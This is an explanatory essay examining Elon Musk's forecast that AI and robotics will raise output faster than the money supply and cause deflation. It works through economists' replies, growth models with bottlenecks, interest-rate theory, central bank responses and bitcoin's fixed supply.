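In the summer of 2025 China's government began a campaign against "involution", its word for ruinous competition, and pressed carmakers and solar companies to stop undercutting one another. By January 2026 factory prices were only 1.4 percent lower than a year earlier. Oil and copper have become much more expensive since then, which raises Chinese factory prices whether or not consumers there are spending more.

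## Could output from advanced AI outgrow the money supply?

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the best-known version of this forecast in a podcast interview on November 30, 2025. He expected AI and robots to raise output so quickly that prices would fall, because "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast". According to Fox Business' *Musk says AI and robotics are 'only' things that can solve massive*, he thought output growth would overtake money growth in "three years or less", or by late 2028. Pringle (2025), in *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*, quotes him as saying that interest rates would then go to zero and the national debt would become a smaller problem.

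In April 2026 Musk called for a "universal high income", paid through federal checks, as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He wrote that the checks would not cause inflation because output would grow far more than the money supply (Fox Business, *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*). In a video clip from that month he described the plan as "basically just issuing money to people" (*Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income And Deflation*). On June 21 he wrote that the Treasury should "send money directly to the people" because the country would "desperately be fighting deflation" (Miami Herald, *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*).

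Musk's November and June statements are hard to reconcile. In November he said the government could not create money fast enough to keep up with output, but in June he said it could create enough to stop deflation, and he wanted it to. If the June statement is right, output can outgrow the money supply only for as long as the government allows it.

### What economists replied

Pringle notes that most commentators expect AI to slow the rise in prices, not reverse it. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, the economist Allison Schrager (2026) responds to Musk's related claim that people will soon have no need to save for retirement. She calls herself an AI optimist but objects that even AI cannot suspend "the basic laws of economics". In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Karl Widerquist (2026), who studies basic income, thinks the forecast about inflation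 could come true but considers it naive and oversimplified.

Peter Earle, an economist, made a fuller objection in *When Billionaires Abolish Economics*, published in The American Spectator. New money gives its recipients a claim on output but does not produce anything. AI may make software and factory goods very cheap, but it will not create more land in Manhattan, and power grids take years to build. Earle therefore expects some prices to collapse while others rise. He is probably right, but this does not rule out deflation, because the average price can fall while land becomes more expensive.

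Steve Hanke, one of the best-known defenders of the quantity theory that Musk relies on, calls it "the truth, an identity" in Fortune (2022). But an identity holds whatever happens, so it cannot show that money will fail to keep up with output. Hanke's account of interest rates in Fortune (2025) is more useful. He argues that slower money growth raises rates at first and then lowers them, as it did in Japan between the mid-1990s and 2019. This gives some support to Musk's forecast of zero interest rates. But Japanese rates were low because spending was weak, and output hardly grew.

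### Deficits, money and debt

In the November interview, Musk also said that the United States was increasing its money supply by running deficits of about $2 trillion a year, and that output had to grow by more than that to prevent inflation.

Whether a deficit creates money depends on who buys the debt. If a pension fund buys a $1 million Treasury bond, it pays from its bank deposit. When the government spends that $1 million on, say, a road builder, the public has as much money as before. If a commercial bank buys the bond, no depositor's balance falls, so the government's spending adds $1 million of deposits. The money supply also grows if the Federal Reserve buys the bond from the pension fund.

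In the 2023 fiscal year the US government ran a deficit of about $1.7 trillion, yet the money supply fell by more than 3 percent. In the year to early 2026 the money supply rose by about $1 trillion, roughly half the deficit. If the whole $2 trillion deficit had become money, the money supply of about $22.5 trillion would have grown 9 percent. With constant velocity, output would then have had to grow 9 percent, or about $2.8 trillion, to keep prices from rising.

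Deflation would make it harder for AI to solve the federal debt problem, which Musk expects it to do. In *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is '1,000% going to go bankrupt'*, Ma (2026) reports that the federal government owed about $38.5 trillion in February 2026 and points out that deflation would make this debt heavier in real terms. If prices fell 19 percent in a year, the debt would be equivalent to $47.7 trillion at the old prices.

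Output would be larger too, so the debt should be compared with income. Government debt is now about 121 percent of GDP. Suppose output grows 30 percent in a year and total spending grows 5 percent. Before any new borrowing, the debt falls to 115 percent of GDP. With the same spending, it would fall just as far if output grew only 3 percent, because falling prices offset the extra output. If the central bank instead keeps inflation at 2 percent, GDP in dollars grows 33 percent and the debt falls to 91 percent of GDP. Fast growth therefore reduces the debt burden quickly only if prices do not fall, although higher interest rates would offset some of this gain as the government refinanced its debt.

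### How much money would be needed

If velocity is constant, the quantity equation shows how fast money would have to grow to keep inflation at 2 percent, and how prices would change if money kept growing at about its present pace.

| Output growth (percent a year) | Money growth needed for 2 percent inflation | Price change if money grows 5 percent | Price change after five such years |
|---|---|---|---|
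| 3 | 5.1 | +1.9 | +10 |
| 10 | 12.2 | −4.5 | −21 |
| 30 | 32.6 | −19.2 | −66 |

American money growth has come close to the largest of these rates. The money supply rose about 27 percent in the year to February 2021, the fastest rate in the official series, which begins in 1959. At 2 percent inflation and constant velocity, that could have supported output growth of about 24 percent. The Federal Reserve bought roughly $3 trillion of assets in about three months of 2020, and the government sent most adults three payments of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400. Velocity fell by about a fifth at first, which delayed inflation, but by June 2022 consumer prices were 9.1 percent higher than a year earlier.

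The Second World War is an even closer comparison, because output was booming too. US real output grew about 17 percent in 1943 as factories built ships and aircraft, and the money supply grew by about a quarter because banks and the Federal Reserve were buying war bonds. Consumer prices rose about 6 percent that year despite price controls. So with a government determined to spend, the money supply has outgrown output even when output was growing 17 percent a year. Neither episode lasted long enough to show whether a country could sustain this for a decade.

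### Weak links

Economists disagree about whether AI could raise growth to 10 or 30 percent a year. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's cost disease to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) and concluded that tasks that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth.

Charles Jones, one of the leaders of the Federal Reserve's new task force on productivity, has since put numbers on this idea. In the model of Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, producing anything takes many tasks, and people cannot easily replace one task with more of another. A house needs both a design and a roof, and a million free designs will not keep the rain out. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, while nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

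(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. At zero, no replacement is possible. As σ approaches 1, the gain becomes unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

| Share of GDP automated with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (all software) | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| One third (half of all paid labor) | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
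| 95 percent | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

The middle row is Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate of a 19 percent gain for all the work a person can do remotely on a computer. If that gain arrived over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth. With ordinary growth of 2.5 percent and spending growth of 5 percent, prices would still rise about 0.7 percent a year. If it all arrived within Musk's three years, output would grow 8.6 percent a year and prices would fall about 3 percent a year, but only for those three years.

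Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which speeds up automation in turn. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth of income per person reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. After that, income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines eventually do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve at those tasks.

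### Robots that build robots

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which capital can in effect reproduce itself, because machines do all the work, including building more machines. A shortage of workers then no longer slows growth. In November, Musk described such a loop, with robots mining the materials for the chips and solar panels that go into more robots. He thought the robots would at that point "decouple from the monetary system".

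Simple arithmetic shows what this requires. Today a dollar of capital produces about 40 cents of output a year, the economy invests about 20 percent of its output, and about 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If capital did all the work and stayed this productive, output would grow 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3 percent a year. If capital also became twice as productive and the economy invested 40 percent of its output, output would grow 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 27 percent a year.

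Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over growth to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), replying to Jones in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, expecting automation to happen much earlier than Jones does. Jones and Tonetti's numbers are also uncertain, because they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, and their results change a lot if the true rate was half their estimate.

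Their central point is still hard to dismiss. With σ at 0.3, AI that can do 95 percent of all work would multiply output by only 3.6. At 30 percent growth a year, output would reach that level in about five years. For growth to continue at that rate, machines would have to do nearly everything, including building power lines and caring for the sick, or people would have to be willing to do without what machines could not provide.

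Bottlenecks also limit deflation because goods that become nearly free lose weight in the price index, while land and personal care gain weight. If bottlenecks last, relative prices would change hugely, but a central bank could keep the price level steady with fairly ordinary money growth. It would need money growth of 33 percent every year only in the explosive case.

### Interest rates when people expect to be rich

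Musk's forecast of zero interest rates also conflicts with the standard theory of a boom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied the growth formula r = ρ + θ × g to advanced AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to be 30 percent richer next year have little reason to save. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 30 percent gives a real interest rate of 31 percent. A serious risk of human extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

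They compared the yields of bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which measure real rates directly, with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Growth over the following 10 to 20 years was faster when real yields had been higher. Long-term forecasts for 89 countries showed a similar link between expected growth and real rates. But growth in their data varied by only a few percentage points, so the real rate of 31 percent comes from the formula, not from observed rates.

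The formula also shows when a central bank would be unable to cut interest rates any further. The table gives the nominal interest rate that would balance saving and investment if spending grew 5 percent a year and everyone shared equally in the growth.

| Output growth (percent) | Price change (percent) | Rate if θ = 0.5 | Rate if θ = 1 | Rate if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
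| 10 | −4.5 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 15.5 |
| 30 | −19.2 | −6.3 | 5.8 | 30.0 |

When θ is 1, faster growth raises the real interest rate by about as much as it lowers inflation, so the nominal rate hardly moves. The nominal rate falls below zero only when growth is very fast and θ is low, meaning people do not much mind if their living standards vary from year to year. Economists usually estimate θ at between 0.5 and 5, and most of these estimates imply that a shared productivity boom would keep nominal rates well above zero, even with falling prices.

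### When the theory fails

The result depends on people expecting the gains to reach them. Suppose a household thinks AI is equally likely to raise its consumption by 50 percent or to eliminate a job and lower its consumption by 30 percent. On average, it expects a 10 percent gain. If that gain were certain, the household would need a real interest rate of about 11 percent to be willing to save a little more. With the risk, it would do so at a real rate of minus 3.6 percent, because a loss would hurt so much. Chow and colleagues accept that greater uncertainty of this kind can lower rates, and mention that entirely new products could keep extra income valuable, which would encourage saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also notes that growth "is not really one thing".

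Concentrated incomes are a more serious problem for the theory. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn and owners of capital spend 40 cents. If workers receive $60 of every $100 of income, consumption is $54 + $16 = $70, and firms must invest the other $30 for everything to be sold. If AI cuts the workers' share to $30, consumption is $27 + $28 = $55, and firms must invest $45. If they want to invest only $35, sales fall $10 short unless interest rates drop enough to encourage more investment.

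In a February 2026 essay, the research firm Citrini imagined a collapse of this kind, in which AI replaces office workers, laid-off workers stop spending, and firms buy still more AI. Basil Halperin objected in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that somebody receives the income from everything produced and has to do something with it. But owners who save their income do not automatically pay for new investment, and at the zero lower bound interest rates cannot fall enough to close the gap. Citrini's scenario therefore requires weak investment, which is hard to reconcile with firms racing to build data centers and robots.

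Evidence from financial markets is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around the dates of 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly after releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the falls mean that investors expected slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Investors could also have expected the gains to go to wealthy people who save a lot. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation, that Treasury investors are implicitly betting on productivity growth, which improves the government's finances.

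Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found the same pattern in estimates of the long-run neutral real rate. These estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI news. AI news therefore does not seem to explain the rise, contrary to Fed governor Michael Barr's expectation that AI will raise the neutral rate. Halperin observed in March 2026 that the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, the highest in two decades or more but far below what 30 percent growth would imply. Either investors do not expect such growth soon, or they do not expect to share in it.

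### What a central bank could do

To prevent deflation, a central bank would first adjust its interest rate. If output grew 10 percent a year and θ were 1, the neutral rate at 2 percent inflation would be about 13 percent. Leaving the Fed's rate at 3.9 percent would then encourage very heavy borrowing, so in a widely shared boom the Fed would be more likely to cause inflation than deflation. If a central bank had set its rate too high, it could cut it by many points, unlike the Bank of Japan in 1999.

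Banks' capital would limit how much money such rate cuts could create. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, and American banks earn roughly 11 or 12 percent a year on it. If they paid no dividends, their lending and deposits could grow at about that rate, which is almost enough for 10 percent output growth. To grow 33 percent a year, they would have to sell huge amounts of new shares, or regulators would have to let them lend more for each dollar of capital. Rate cuts would also not be enough if incomes became so concentrated that the neutral rate fell below zero.

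The central bank could then buy assets. To raise the money supply by 33 percent a year through purchases alone, the Fed would have to buy about $7.3 trillion of assets from the public in the first year and $30 trillion over three years, about as much as all the federal debt that investors and the Fed now hold. In normal times the Fed can legally buy little except government-backed securities, so Congress would probably have to authorize purchases of shares and company bonds like those the Bank of Japan has made. The sellers might hold on to their new deposits, as many did after 2008. The purchases would also raise share and bond prices, which would help owners of capital most, even though in this situation they already save too much.

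Using the new money to finance transfers would put it in the hands of people more likely to spend it. The Treasury would send out checks and sell bonds to cover the cost, and the Fed would buy the same amount of bonds. Supplying all the money needed this way would take about $8,000 a person in the first year in the example with 10 percent growth, and about $21,000 with 30 percent growth. The Fed cannot send such checks itself, and Congress might find them hard to stop. The right amount also depends on output growth, which statisticians measure only afterward. If the government paid out enough for 10 percent growth and output grew only 3 percent, prices would rise about 9 percent.

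Creating money this way would also have a cost, because most of the money would end up as reserves, on which the Fed pays interest. At an interest rate of 13 percent, each $1 trillion of transfers would cost $130 billion a year, about as much as Treasury borrowing would. Musk's plan to issue money therefore avoids the cost of borrowing only when interest rates are near zero.

Lost wages are a different problem, which taxes could pay to remedy. In the example with concentrated incomes, sales fell short by $10. Taxing owners $20 and paying it to workers would lower owners' spending by $8 and raise workers' spending by $18, closing the gap without new money. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) describes such redistribution as the familiar proposal, to which Musk added the claim about inflation. The Social Credit movement's national dividend rested on a similar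 hope that new money would only fill a gap in spending. Halperin thinks monetary policy can avoid making the transition worse, but that sharing the gains is a job for governments.

A central bank could also let prices fall, as supporters of the productivity norm recommend. Halperin and Daniele Caratelli formalized their argument about needless price changes in a model where each change costs a firm something, such as the wages of staff who relabel shelves. Halperin therefore favors keeping total spending or money wages on a steady path, so that only firms whose productivity has changed need new prices.

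That argument is weaker when AI improves nearly every firm. If 95 firms in 100 halve their costs, steady wages require those 95 to cut their prices. If wages double, the 95 can leave their prices alone and only the other five have to raise theirs. The price level stays nearly constant, but every wage has to change. Falling prices would also put a restaurant owner who has old debts and no productivity gain in the same position as a wheat farmer in the 1890s.

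### If people hold more money, or less

All of these figures assume constant velocity, which fast deflation would probably reduce. If prices fall 4.5 percent a year, cash gains purchasing power without any risk, so people have a reason to hold more of it. Between 1880 and 1896, American velocity fell 3.7 percent a year. If it did so again while output grew 10 percent and money 5 percent, prices would fall 8 percent a year instead of 4.5. To keep inflation at 2 percent, money would have to grow 16.5 percent a year.

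High interest rates would push velocity the other way. If safe investments paid 13 percent, few people would keep much money in accounts that paid nothing, and AI software could move spare cash into better investments every day. If velocity rose 5 percent a year, money growth of about 7 percent would be enough for 10 percent output growth at 2 percent inflation. Halperin cites an old idea from the economist Fischer Black, who imagined shoppers paying directly with assets such as index fund shares. The measured money supply would then mean very little. So even if output grew faster than M2, as Musk expects, that alone would not cause deflation. Total spending would have to grow more slowly than output, and a central bank can watch spending directly.

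### Money of fixed supply

A currency whose supply cannot respond would behave as Musk describes. The rules of bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, limit it to 21 million coins, of which about 20 million already exist. Miners add a block of transactions to its network about every ten minutes and currently receive 3.125 new coins for each one, so the supply grows about 0.8 percent a year. That payment halves roughly every four years. When more people mine, the network keeps the pace steady by making mining harder, so a higher price does not bring out more coins, whereas a higher gold price eventually brought out more gold.

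If people set all prices in bitcoin and velocity were constant, prices would now fall about 2 percent a year with output growth of 3 percent, 8 percent with growth of 10 percent, and 22 percent with growth of 30 percent. At 30 percent growth, someone who borrowed one bitcoin for a year would repay 29 percent more purchasing power than they borrowed, plus interest. *A Theory of Value Growth* (2026) argues that growth causes deflation when nobody can freely expand the monetary base, as under the gold standard, and that this hurts borrowers even if growth continues. Banks could create deposits on top of bitcoin as they did on top of gold, but no central bank could create more coins during a run.

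Bitcoin supporters have begun to cite Musk's forecast, according to *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* (Colliander, 2026), an article on a Swedish business site. This is an odd argument for bitcoin, which people buy partly because they expect governments to create too many dollars. If output outgrows the supply of dollars, dollars gain purchasing power too. The forecast supports the case for bitcoin only if the government responds to deflation by creating more money than it needs to. Because almost nobody sets wages or prices in bitcoin, its fixed supply does not limit spending in dollars.
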